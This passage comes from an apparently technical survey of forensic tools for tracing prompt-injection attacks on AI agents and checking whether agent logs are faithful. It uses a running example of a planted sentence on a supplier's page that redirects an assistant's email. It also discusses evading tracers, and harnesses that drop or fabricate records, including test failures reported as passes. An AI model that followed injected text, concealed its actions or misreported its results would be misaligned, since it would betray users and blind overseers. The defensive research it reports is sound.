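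A second approach scores how much each passage in the prompt contributed to the output. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights, the model's internal measures of how strongly it draws on each earlier token. Averaging the weights over a whole passage is noisy, so the method averages only the highest-scoring tokens. If several passages push the model towards the same output, its attention spreads across them, so the method also repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages. On one question-answering dataset, precision and recall were both 0.95, compared with 0.80 for an earlier method. Each trace took about 10 seconds instead of more than 100.

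*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower problem of finding injected instructions or data within a contaminated text. It splits the text into segments and identifies those that contain the injected material.

Either method might find the hidden sentence on the supplier's page. But scoring explains one output at a time, so in the GitHub attack it could link the release page to the cleared memory without revealing the SSH key. Attention weights are also unavailable for most hosted models. *AttnTrace* proposes using an open model instead, but the scores then describe what influenced the open model rather than the hosted one.

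The third approach removes an input and checks whether the action still occurs. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines this with text matching in a system called NeuroTaint. The system first checks whether the action's arguments contain text from an untrusted source, including paraphrases. If not, it replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and checks whether the agent would still make the call. In the published prompt, a judge model predicts the answer, so the agent isn't rerun. Prediction takes less compute than a rerun, but the judge may be wrong about what the agent would have done.

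Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they had written. In half of them, untrusted text was meant to influence a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 200. FIDES, the baseline, wrongly flagged 106. The comparison is a little unfair, because FIDES is designed to block any risky path in advance, whereas an investigator needs to know which paths mattered.

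Removal can also identify too many causes or too few. Without the buyer's message, the assistant would never have opened the supplier's page, so the message counts as a cause of the second email. But if the attacker had planted the same sentence on two pages, removing either one might change nothing. *AttriGuard* (2026) avoids the first problem by using a narrower test of whether the user's task would still justify the call if tool results could supply facts and parameters but could not redirect the agent. Repeated removal also requires more computation as the run gets longer and more actions are examined, according to *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026).

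### How AgentTracer works

Yao and colleagues observe that an injection gives the agent a second task. The tool calls for that task may share no data, but they all serve the attacker's goal. AgentTracer therefore looks for calls that the user's request does not cover and connects them through the agent's logged reasoning.

The reconstruction method first searches the log, from newest to oldest, for calls that match the suspicious action. For each match, it keeps only the log entries between the user's request and that call. It drops failed calls, since they cannot have been steps in the attack.

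AgentTracer then builds an intent graph. The nodes are the user's request and the objects that tool calls retrieved or created, such as a web page or a sent email. Each edge is a tool call and runs from what prompted it to what it produced. To identify what prompted a call, AgentTracer uses a language model to extract the sources, the intended operation and the expected result from the reasoning the agent logged beforehand. It adds the edge only if it can match these details to a call that succeeded. The graph can therefore connect two calls that have no data in common if the agent's reasoning indicates that the result of one led to the other.

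AgentTracer then works out what the user authorised. Requests rarely list every permitted step, so it uses a knowledge base covering 11 classes of operation, such as reading, deleting or sending. For each class, the knowledge base sets out which supporting steps may come first, what the agent may do if something fails, which targets are in scope and which conditions to check. Suppose a user writes that if the payroll in a spreadsheet exceeds $1 million, the agent should summarise the file and send only the summary to an outside auditor. This request authorises the agent to find and read the file, although the user did not mention those steps, but not to send the whole file.

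AgentTracer checks each call's action, target and constraints against every step of the authorised task. The call is in scope if it fits at least one step without violating any of the three. For the supplier attack, the result should look like this:

| Tool call | Basis given in the agent's reasoning | Check against the buyer's request |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the page | The buyer's message | In scope |
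| Email the colleague | The page | In scope: the buyer named this recipient |
| Email the outside address | The page | Out of scope: wrong recipient and wrong contents |

Finally, AgentTracer starts from the suspicious action and follows out-of-scope calls backwards until there are no more. Here it goes from the second email to the page and stops, because fetching the page was in scope. The page came from outside, so AgentTracer reports an injection. It names the page as the source and the line where the page's text entered the log as the injection point. If the trail had ended at something internal, AgentTracer would not have reported an injection, because the agent might simply have made a mistake.

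Some requests let a file fill in missing details. If the user says "pay the bill in bill.txt", the file may supply the payee and the amount. If the user asks the agent to configure a system according to a manual, the manual may supply the steps. This is sensible, but an attacker who could edit the manual might add a step that passes the check.

### The test among 9,000 ordinary tool calls

Yao and colleagues ran attacks from two benchmarks and kept the logs of those that succeeded, 356 from AgentDyn and 936 from InjecAgent. They marked the injection point and the malicious calls in each log by hand. They then mixed these logs with five months of ordinary activity from a Codex environment, which contained 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls.

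On 300 attacks from each benchmark, AgentTracer recognised an average of 97.34% as injections and located the exact injection point in 94.17%. On average, 93.56% of the calls it listed belonged to the attack (path precision), and it recovered 90.25% of the malicious calls.

A separate test on 100 attacks compared it with seven alternatives. Codex and OpenClaw, both general-purpose agents, read the logs directly. *ARGUS* (2026) is a defence that checks whether a complete and harmless chain of causes supports each action. AuthGraph compares an action's provenance with what the user authorised, and AgentArmor applies program analysis to the agent's trace.

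| Method | Recognised the injection | Located the injection point | Malicious calls recovered | Path precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 93% | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| OpenClaw | 89% | 69% | 45% | 50% |
| Agent-BOM | 52% | 43% | 51% | 46% |
| NeuroTaint | 98% | 40% | 48% | 91% |
| AuthGraph | 100% | 68% | 88% | 75% |
| AgentArmor | 99% | 76% | 94% | 54% |
| ARGUS | 95% | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| AgentTracer | 98% | 94% | 88% | 93% |

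AgentTracer's lead in locating the injection point is too large to be explained by sampling error. The general-purpose agents usually recognised that an injection had happened and often found where it entered, but they missed more than half of the malicious calls. An investigator relying on one of them could easily overlook the SSH key.

The ranking of the older methods is less certain. Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of them from published descriptions because complete code was unavailable. Agent-BOM may also have lacked the evidence it needs. Li and colleagues collected that evidence with a plugin that recorded how OpenClaw assembled each prompt, and they warn that coarse logs leave the graph incomplete. Agent-BOM's 43% may therefore reflect the logs as much as the method.

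On another 100 attacks, the full AgentTracer system located 91% of injection points. This fell to 64% when a model judged directly whether each call departed from the request, without the structured authorisation, and to 74% when the system connected calls in time order without using the logged reasoning.

### How hard the test was

AgentTracer receives the suspicious action at the start. Once it has found the matching call, it can ignore almost everything outside that one request, so the test is less severe than it sounds, even with about 3,000 ordinary tool calls for every call in an attack. When Yao and colleagues had a model search the full history instead, accuracy fell only from 91% to 89%, although the analysis took 31% longer and used 51% more tokens. The harder problem is separating malicious from legitimate calls within a single request.

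The method's main limitation is that somebody has to notice the second email before tracing can begin, and the detection experiments suggest that this may be the hardest part. AgentTracer could start from a detector's alerts instead, but it would then have to handle many false alarms, and Yao and colleagues did not test the full system on those.

They did test the authorisation check on 100 logs without attacks. After they set aside 25 calls in which the agent had in fact departed from the request, the check wrongly flagged 13 of the remaining 369, or 3.5%. They did not run the backward trace on these logs, so it is unknown how often AgentTracer would wrongly attribute the agent's own error to an outside page. Its rules allow this. If the agent misread an honest supplier's page and emailed the prices to the contact address on it, the trail would lead from an out-of-scope email to an outside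 page, just as in an attack.

AgentTracer assumes that the attacker cannot alter the logs or the user's request. It covers only attacks that lead to tool calls, so it would miss a page that made the agent write a misleading summary. If the agent runs a malicious script, AgentTracer can trace the call that started the script, but it needs operating-system records to show what the script did.

Tracing the delayed version of the supplier attack requires a further step, from the false note in memory back to the session that wrote it. AgentTracer can in principle search older logs for that write and join the two graphs. In an exploratory test on 45 attacks that crossed sessions, it located more than 85% of injection points. Yao and colleagues left this result out of their formal evaluation because the sample was too small and narrow.

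### What remains without the text

AgentTracer needs the user's request, the agent's reasoning, and the arguments and results of its tools, none of which OpenTelemetry records by default. For the supplier attack, the remaining metadata would show one retrieval and two emails. That might be enough for a good guess, because the assistant read only one page. If it had read many, the trace would not help identify which one contained the attack.

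A company might also record everything except the reasoning, either by choice or because its model provider withholds it. The 74% result from connecting calls in time order gives some idea of how much this would weaken tracing, though a better method might do better with the same logs. The loss was greater for the attack chain, where the share of malicious calls recovered fell from 90% to 59%. No experiment has measured tracing on metadata alone.

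Even a log with full text may not help a developer find the fault in the code. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) describes an analyst investigating an attack on GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent. The analyst used the log to narrow the cause to knowledge-base retrieval. But that feature corresponds to many function calls in the source code, and the log did not record which one brought in the malicious text.

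### Whether the stated reasoning is the real cause

AgentTracer's edges come from what the agent wrote before each call, which may not be what caused the call. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that generated reasoning can be unfaithful, so they match each stated decision to a tool call that succeeded. This confirms that the agent did what it said it would, but not that it acted for the reason it gave.

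For example, the assistant might write that it is sending the prices "to keep the supplier's records up to date" and never mention the page. AgentTracer would probably still flag the email, since the buyer did not authorise that recipient, but the graph might have no edge back to the page. An attacker could try to cause this by wording the hidden sentence as a reminder of something the buyer had already requested. Yao and colleagues did not test attacks designed to mislead the tracer, which uses a language model to read text that an attacker may have influenced.

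The 94% result is still evidence that an agent's reasoning is often a useful guide to an attack's source. The annotators marked where the malicious text entered the log, and the agents' reasoning usually led back to that point. However, these were benchmark attacks, and the people who wrote them had no reason to hide from an investigator.

A cautious investigator could use AgentTracer to find the most likely source, then rerun the request several times with and without that source. The trace would greatly reduce the number of candidates to test, and the reruns would test the Trigger edge directly. This approach would also suit cases where the provider returns only a summary of the reasoning.

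### Finding faults that nobody planted

Researchers who study ordinary failures face a similar problem and have reported much lower scores. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The task is to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

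People also found the task difficult. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total on the annotations and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several defensible explanations, so there may not always be a single correct step.

Scores have risen considerably since then. In August, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reported finding the right step in 55.2% of runs from automatically generated systems and 29.3% of the longer runs from a hand-built system. The method builds a graph of how earlier outputs affected later ones, then has a model work backwards through it and check each link against the log. In October, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues,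 2026) reported scores of up to 52.4% on the shorter runs and 39.3% on the longer ones from simply prompting recent commercial models. These percentages are consistent with a subset of about 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the higher score on long runs may be partly luck.

Better models account for much of this progress. With Anthropic's Opus 5, Bakish and colleagues found the right step in 46.4% of the automatically generated runs from the raw log alone. Grouping consecutive entries by agent raised that to 48.8%. The same change raised the older Sonnet 4's accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4%. Structure therefore helped the weaker model far more. Yao and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash for every method that needed a model, so a stronger model reading the raw logs might close part of the gap between Codex and AgentTracer.

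AgentTracer's 94% and the 55% on Who&When measure different skills. Tracing an injection is probably easier than tracing an ordinary failure, provided the log contains the injected text. An injection introduces foreign text at a specific line, and the resulting actions conflict with the user's request. An ordinary failure may begin with a slightly wrong assumption that looks reasonable until much later.

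Planted faults can also be easier to find than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined benchmarks that contain errors inserted into agents' runs. In one set of 311 runs, a simple word-based classifier that read each step in isolation found the faulty step every time, because the inserted errors had a recognisable style. GPT-4.1 found it in 59% of the runs. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 66% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones.

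The attacks in AgentTracer's test were planted too, and nobody has checked them for similar clues. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing every method with rules that ignore the content, such as always choosing the last step. A suitable rule for AgentTracer would be to blame the last outside text the agent read before the first unauthorised call. That rule might score well if most requests in the benchmarks involve only one or two outside texts. Yao and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

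### Graphs for human reviewers

A company may not want software to decide what caused an incident, especially if the answer could lead to a dismissal or a lawsuit. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that helps a person check an agent's work but gives no verdict itself. It runs alongside Codex and turns a session into a claim-to-evidence graph. The reviewer starts from something the agent reported, such as "all tests pass", and follows links to the files, commands and checks behind it.

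The graph has three layers. The bottom layer contains records copied from the session by fixed rules. A language model builds the two layers above it by grouping related records into pieces of evidence, then grouping the evidence into phases such as planning, editing and checking. The model also adds links, for example to show that a command produced a file or that a test checked a change. The upper layers are interpretations and may be wrong, so every item links back to the original records.

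Kim, Miao and Liu tried the tool on two harmless tasks. In one, Codex added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. In its final message, Codex reported one passing test run. The tool's graph showed two runs, and showed that Codex had added a check for missing nodes only after the first. A reviewer could therefore see from the graph, but not from the final message, which test covered which part of the code.

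In this demonstration, Kim, Miao and Liu did not compare reviewers who had the graph with reviewers who had only the log, and they did not include an attack.

For the supplier request, a reviewer might start from the assistant's claim that the colleague has the summary. The links would lead to the first email and the supplier's page, and the claim would hold up. The second email supports no claim, so a reviewer who checked only the claims could miss it. Someone who looked at the whole graph and asked what each action was for would spot it more easily. LEDGER could help by highlighting actions that support none of the agent's claims. The LEDGER paper already suggests highlighting claims that have no support.

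## Record-checking experiments: whether a log matches what happened

AgentTracer and LEDGER both assume the log is accurate. If the harness had left the second email out of its transcript, AgentTracer would have nothing to trace, and a reviewer using LEDGER would see an ordinary session. Dai and colleagues call a record hearsay if the only evidence for it comes from the harness. Their benchmark measures how well people, models and software can check whether such a record matches what happened.

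### Sixteen frameworks with one writer each

Dai and colleagues first examined the source code of sixteen open-source agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and SWE-agent. They looked for a protected record that an outsider could check against something the framework had not written. They did not count a hash chain that a framework computes over its own log.

None of the sixteen kept such a record. Three had an append-only audit log that an outsider could use only by trusting the framework, and the other thirteen had no such log. Fourteen either kept no lasting record of a session or rewrote or deleted it in normal operation.

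Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, read the code three times to score each property. It was not told what the researchers expected, and it had to cite a real file and line. A DeepSeek model repeated the scoring and also found no independent record. People rechecked 33 scores for other properties and agreed with 26, but they did not recheck the scores for this one. The audit covers only the frameworks themselves, and a company using one could still keep an independent record by adding a gateway.

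### Entries that went missing or appeared by mistake

The audit left open whether harness records are wrong in ordinary use. Dai and colleagues found that the released version of SWE-agent, a coding agent, lost log entries. If the model requests several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, sends the model an error message and prompts it again, without saving the rejected reply or the error. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved records were missing 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, across 19 of the runs. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 had an argument that SWE-agent does not accept, and two remain unexplained.

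The refused calls never ran, so the record still listed the actions SWE-agent took. But David C advised watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries. A harness that discards refused calls removes that warning sign.

The fault was also more common with some models than others. Dai and colleagues found misleading gaps or labels in 4 of 28 SWE-agent records with Claude Sonnet 5 and 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company that tested its logging with one model could therefore start losing entries after switching to another, even with the same harness.

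A log can also contain actions the agent never took. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined public records from HAL, a leaderboard for AI agents. In one benchmark, agents change flight bookings for simulated customers. The grading code replayed the correct actions in the same environment the agent had used, and HAL stored them as the agent's own. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of the records, the complete correct sequence was listed even though the agent had made no tool calls. Liu found the fault by comparing the records with raw logs of the models' output, and HAL's maintainers confirmed it.

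Zhao and colleagues assume in their formal argument that the audited party never logs an action the agent did not take. The HAL records show that an ordinary bug can violate this assumption.

### What readers could tell from the record

To find out how well readers can judge a record, Dai and colleagues ran five coding harnesses on fourteen tasks, twice each. Eight tasks recreated failures from production systems, such as a "dry run" option that changed data anyway. The other six came from a public benchmark of real software bugs.

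Three models then read the 140 records and had to reconstruct the agent's steps, name the fault in the code and cite passages as evidence. A program labelled each cited passage by who had written it. Thirty-three volunteers, acquaintances of the researchers, did parts of the same work.

The researchers also made 115 altered copies of records, each with one message removed, rewritten or invented. Volunteers had to say whether the copy they read had been altered, and none saw both versions of the same record.

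| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered copies | Flagged unaltered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Volunteers, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% |

Claude was the most useful reader because it caught about half of the alterations with few false alarms. Gemini caught more, but mostly because it tended to flag any record as altered. Omissions were especially hard to find. Claude detected 39% of omissions and 66% of invented messages, while the volunteers detected 35% and 46%.

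These rates depend on how hard the alterations are to spot. Dai and colleagues kept improving their script until Claude, shown both copies side by side, could pick the altered one only 57.5% of the time. But some rewrites changed a test's verdict to a pass and left its error message in place, a mistake a careful forger would avoid. A stronger model might catch more of these mistakes.

The models also overrated their evidence. They described 87% to 96% of their citations as corroborated, meaning that something besides the agent's own account supported them. The labelling program classed only 41% to 69% as corroborated, and even that was too high, because it counted tool output that the harness had copied into its own record. Only 16% to 22% of citations pointed to text the harness had not written. A model's incident report could therefore contain dozens of accurate quotations and still depend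 almost entirely on the harness.

Claude's answers also depended on how the question was worded. In 14 runs, the researchers made aider, one of the harnesses, add a false closing statement that all the tests had passed. When they asked Claude what had happened, it quoted the statement as the agent's report every time. When they asked whether the record was faithful, it objected to the statement every time, but it also called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful.

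### What a hash chain can detect

Those 14 runs were half of a 28-run test of hash chains. In the other 14, aider left the model's first reply out of its record. A hash chain computed over what aider wrote verified in all 28 runs.

A chain of three entries shows why. In this example, the log represents each action in the supplier attack as a number: 214 for fetching the page, 530 for the email to the colleague and 871 for the email to the outside address. The first hash is the first entry, 214. Each later hash is the remainder when 31 times the previous hash, plus the new entry, is divided by 997.

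*hash 2 = remainder of (31 × 214 + 530) ÷ 997 = 185*

*hash 3 = remainder of (31 × 185 + 871) ÷ 997 = 624*

Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two texts with the same hash. The table covers two separate cases, one in which someone changes the second entry from 530 to 531 and one in which the third entry disappears. The last column assumes that an outside party received the final hash when the harness finished writing the log.

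| What happened | Hashes in the log | Chain checked alone | Checked against the outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 214, 185, 624 | Verifies | Matches |
| Someone later edits entry 2 | 214, 185, 624 | Fails: entry 2 now gives 186 | Fails |
| Someone edits entry 2 and recomputes the hashes | 214, 186, 655 | Verifies | Fails: 655 instead of 624 |
| Someone later deletes entry 3 | 214, 185 | Verifies | Fails: 185 instead of 624 |
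| The harness never writes entry 3 | 214, 185 | Verifies | Matches: the outside party received 185 |

The last two logs are identical, but the outside copy reveals the deletion because the outside party received 624 before the deletion. The last row shows the kind of omission that Zhao and colleagues proved no seal on the log can reveal. A false entry also gets a valid hash if the harness writes it during the run, as aider did with its closing statement.

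### Stronger seals

*Agent Flight Recorder* adds two layers to the chain. It groups every 100 entries into a Merkle tree, which combines their hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, covers them all. It then hashes each root together with the previous published hash and publishes the result on a public blockchain that the operator cannot later edit. Because the published hashes are linked, deleting a whole group leaves a visible gap.

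The test used an artificial log of 10,000 entries, with tampering at ten positions. A plain hash chain detected edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry stores its hash. The Merkle trees detected those changes too. Only publishing the hashes exposed forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of a log with the same beginning and shows them to different people. The plain chain detected none of the ten forks because each version is consistent by itself.

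The full system added a median of about 48 microseconds per entry. At the paper's assumed fees, publishing the hashes for 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. An attacker could still rewrite entries made since the last publication, a window of up to 100 seconds at one entry per second. The blockchain holds no log text, so if the company loses the entries, the published hash proves only that they existed.

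*Agent Flight Recorder* considers a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and recommends a blockchain for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists trusted timestamping services and public transparency logs as alternatives to a blockchain, but warns that an append-only log under the operator's own control still requires people to trust the operator.

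*Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly does not aim to log every tool call, because a call that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. The paper suggests running the tool gateway on protected hardware that can prove which code it is running. This would make a bypass harder, but nobody has yet built it into the system.

### Comparing two records of the same run

Dai and colleagues instead created an independent record, which they call a ledger (unrelated to the LEDGER tool). Every harness has to call a model and act on a computer, so they recorded at those two points. A proxy between the harness and the model copied every request and reply, and an operating-system monitor logged every process that started and every file that changed.

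Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record, without using a language model. It reports ledger messages missing from the record as omissions, and record messages with no match in the ledger as invented or rewritten. Each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines to split the file into messages, and most also need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself.

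On the 28 false aider records, the comparison found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented statements. The later tests used records that the rules' authors had not seen:

| Records | Alterations reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 without exemptions added later |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
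| Runs with GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The second row is the best evidence, because Dai and colleagues committed the rules and exemptions before any of the runs. They wrote some of the first row's exemptions after reading the records, so the single false alarm makes that result look better than it should. The 52 in the third row includes five omissions that the original scoring script could not find in opencode's exported database, which the researchers counted after decoding the export.

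The comparison also reported missing messages in 15 of the 84 unaltered records. The messages were tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped, so the reports were correct. To check whether the rules were too loose, the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with ledgers from different runs, and the software flagged every one.

One of the two missed alterations changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool result of a run. The harness never sent that result to the model, so the result did not pass through the proxy. A dishonest operator might well want to use this gap.

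A harness could also give the model the same false result that it writes in its record. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues set up a harness to report failed tests as passed to both the model and the record. It did so in 11 runs, and the proxy copied the false result into the ledger each time. The operating-system side had separately logged the exit code, which shows whether the test program succeeded. The exit code exposed all 11 false results and raised no false alarms in 14 runs where the harness's reports were accurate.

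The researchers then gave a model the rules and asked it to write 100 false entries that would escape detection. The 35 entries that repeated a genuine sentence all succeeded, because the software checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger, while the 65 with new text all failed. With a one-line change, the software caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 genuine records from the cline harness.

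User messages remain a weak point because the comparison from record to ledger skips them. In the supplier example, a harness could add a fake message in which the buyer approved the second email, and the software would not report it. The company would still need a separate record of approvals.

Giving the model readers the ledger helped much less than comparing the records mechanically. The readers' success at naming the fault changed by at most about two percentage points. Most of what they cited from the ledger was the agent's own words, and a second copy of those words shows only that the agent said them. Dai and colleagues did not test whether readers with the ledger found more alterations.

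If the harness had left the second email out of its record, the comparison should have found the model's request for it in the ledger. But if the harness recorded the attack accurately, the two records would match and the software would report nothing.

### Cost and actions that bypass the ledger

The proxy added a median of 1.2 milliseconds to each model call. The ledger needs about 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks, but in practice it took up 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

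Preventing a bypass took more work. In the runs with GPT-5.5, each harness could reach the network only through the proxy, and its database account could not write the ledger's independent entries. No outside connection succeeded. In the earlier set-up, the harnesses had access to a shared database account and could have inserted false entries, though none did.

This confinement also prevented aider from downloading its list of model settings when Dai and colleagues repeated the aider test, so aider fell back to a much lower output limit. Seven runs ended after one model call, and the researchers had to set the limit by hand and start again.

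The supplier assistant would be harder to confine than a coding agent because it has to fetch web pages and send email. The company would need to send each kind of traffic through a logging gateway, and traffic on any route it forgot would bypass the ledger. Local monitoring may also miss what a remote service did. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an agent asks a support service to create a ticket, and the service does so, but the agent's program crashes before recording the result. The result never reaches the model, so a proxy on the model traffic would not capture it either. An investigator would have to ask the support service whether the ticket was created.

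The sandbox operator could also rewrite the ledger. Dai and colleagues tested a way to detect this by comparing the ledger with the model provider's stored copies of the calls. They retrieved copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and each matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only about 73% of calls, though all of those matched. The operator could rewrite the ledger's entries for the remaining calls without being detected by this comparison.

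### Hosted agents

The experiments are most relevant to a company that runs its own harness and buys access to a model, but they covered only coding tasks of at most seven minutes. The company would also have to update its rules when the harness changes its record format, as OpenClaw did when it moved its transcripts to a database.

With a hosted agent, the vendor may run both the harness and the model. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes one such service, Claude Managed Agents, whose append-only session log contains every model call, tool call and result. Many harnesses record less, but the customer cannot check this log by putting a proxy between the harness and the model, since both run at Anthropic. Anthropic's stored copies of the model calls would not be an independent check either, because Anthropic also writes the session log. Relying on the vendor's records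 may be acceptable to a customer investigating its own staff, but less so in a dispute with the vendor.

The customer can still record part of the run. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, customers can run the agent's commands in a sandbox on their own infrastructure, where they could log processes, files and network connections, much as *AgentSight* does. A test's exit code could then expose a falsely reported result, but these records would not show that the session log had left out or invented a message from the model.

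If the vendor also runs the sandbox, the only remaining sources of independent evidence are the services the agent calls. *Notarized Agents* proposes signed receipts for this situation, in which the agent's owner controls none of the machines. Each receipt contains hashes of the request and the response, so it could be used to verify a copy of an email but not to recover a lost one. The paper acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. If the mail service in the supplier example issued them, the buyer's company would have one for each of the two emails, even if the session log contained only the first.

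## Legal duties, draft standards and the costs of recording more

Mail services have no reason yet to issue signed receipts, and many companies have little reason to keep the prompts an investigator would need. The EU AI Act will require some AI systems to keep logs, but it doesn't specify most of what the logs must contain, and data protection law limits what companies may store.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

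According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk AI system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and helping the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation.

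Article 12 lists minimum log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. These systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 does not mention prompts, tool arguments or approvals.

The table combines the examples given by the National Law Review with the dates on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page.

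| High-risk systems | Examples | Article 12 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems (Annex III) | Employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement, critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products already under EU safety law (Annex I) | Medical devices, machinery | 2 August 2028 |

The Annex III rules would have applied from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them.

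The buyer's assistant would probably fall into neither group. Article 12 would probably apply if the company used the same software to screen job applicants. In that case, an attacker could hide an instruction in a CV instead of a supplier's page.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, for providers; European Commission, *Article 26*, for deployers). Six calendar months are 181 to 184 days, so a company relying on LangSmith's 180-day tier would fall just short unless it also exported its traces. If a vendor runs the whole agent and keeps the logs, the deployer may have no logs to retain.

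A trace with only tool names and times might satisfy Article 12. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* page suggests a more useful reading, in which a log of the model's calls helps to identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. But Article 12 does not clearly require this, and Zhao and colleagues point out that it does not specify which records would settle a claim about an agent or who should write them.

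### Two draft standards

Two draft standards are meant to fill in the details: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that builds on it. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard supplies the technical method and the European one connects it to the AI Act. If the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

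ISO/IEC 24970 reached the vote on its final draft on 28 August 2026, according to the ISO record that Zhao and colleagues cite. The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for comment on 28 May and had the status "Under Approval" in late September. Its catalogue page gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, which would leave companies about six months before the Annex III rules apply.

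ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2025) makes risk the main basis for deciding which events to log. A company must explain and justify its criteria, along with any limits it sets for privacy or storage. The system must make it possible to trace links between events, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A company that has not identified prompt injection as a risk could therefore decide that it does not need to trace links between a web page and an email.

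The draft's introduction acknowledges a difficulty with this approach: developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises what the draft would have logs record. Much of it concerns errors, including error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, but the supplier attack produces no errors. The draft also lists attacks as a reason to create a log entry, but that helps only if something recognises the attack.

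CEN's draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. In the supplier attack, the software was the right version and sending email was part of its job. An auditor would need to know at least the recipient of the second email to argue that it was outside that purpose, but could reach this conclusion without finding the hidden sentence.

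The same draft counts something as harm only if it injures people's health or interferes with their fundamental rights. Leaked job applications would probably qualify, because the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right, but leaked supplier prices probably would not. If the harm is irreversible, the company must keep its logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. That could take much more than six months, and the longer retention would help in investigating attacks that pass through memory.

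The draft also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", so a valid hash chain would not be enough to show integrity in this sense.

### Logging an email without its recipient

Two documents from technical bodies outside the EU process are more specific about log fields, but neither creates a legal duty. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a September 2026 working draft called *AI Identity Management System*. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025.

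According to Zhao and colleagues, the IETF draft lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. They include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. OWASP's guidance on tool misuse recommends logging those arguments. For the supplier attack, assuming the log is otherwise complete, the difference would be:

| Investigator's question | Log with the action only | Log with the action and recipient |
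|---|---|---|
| How many emails did the agent send? | Two | Two |
| Did any of them leave the company? | Unknown | Yes, one |
| Did permission to email the colleague cover both? | Unknown | No, only the first |
| Which text led to the second email? | Unknown | Unknown, but the investigator can search any stored text for the address |

The mail service's own log may show the missing recipient. But some tools keep no such log, and the company may not be able to get another organisation's records.

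The IETF draft is stricter about approvals. It does not count a confirmation in the agent's own interface as authorisation unless it is linked to a grant from the authorisation server. Zhao and colleagues suggest also tying each approval to the exact arguments it covers and adding those arguments to the minimum fields. They also want each company to name an independent writer for every class of consequential action.

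### The case against recording everything

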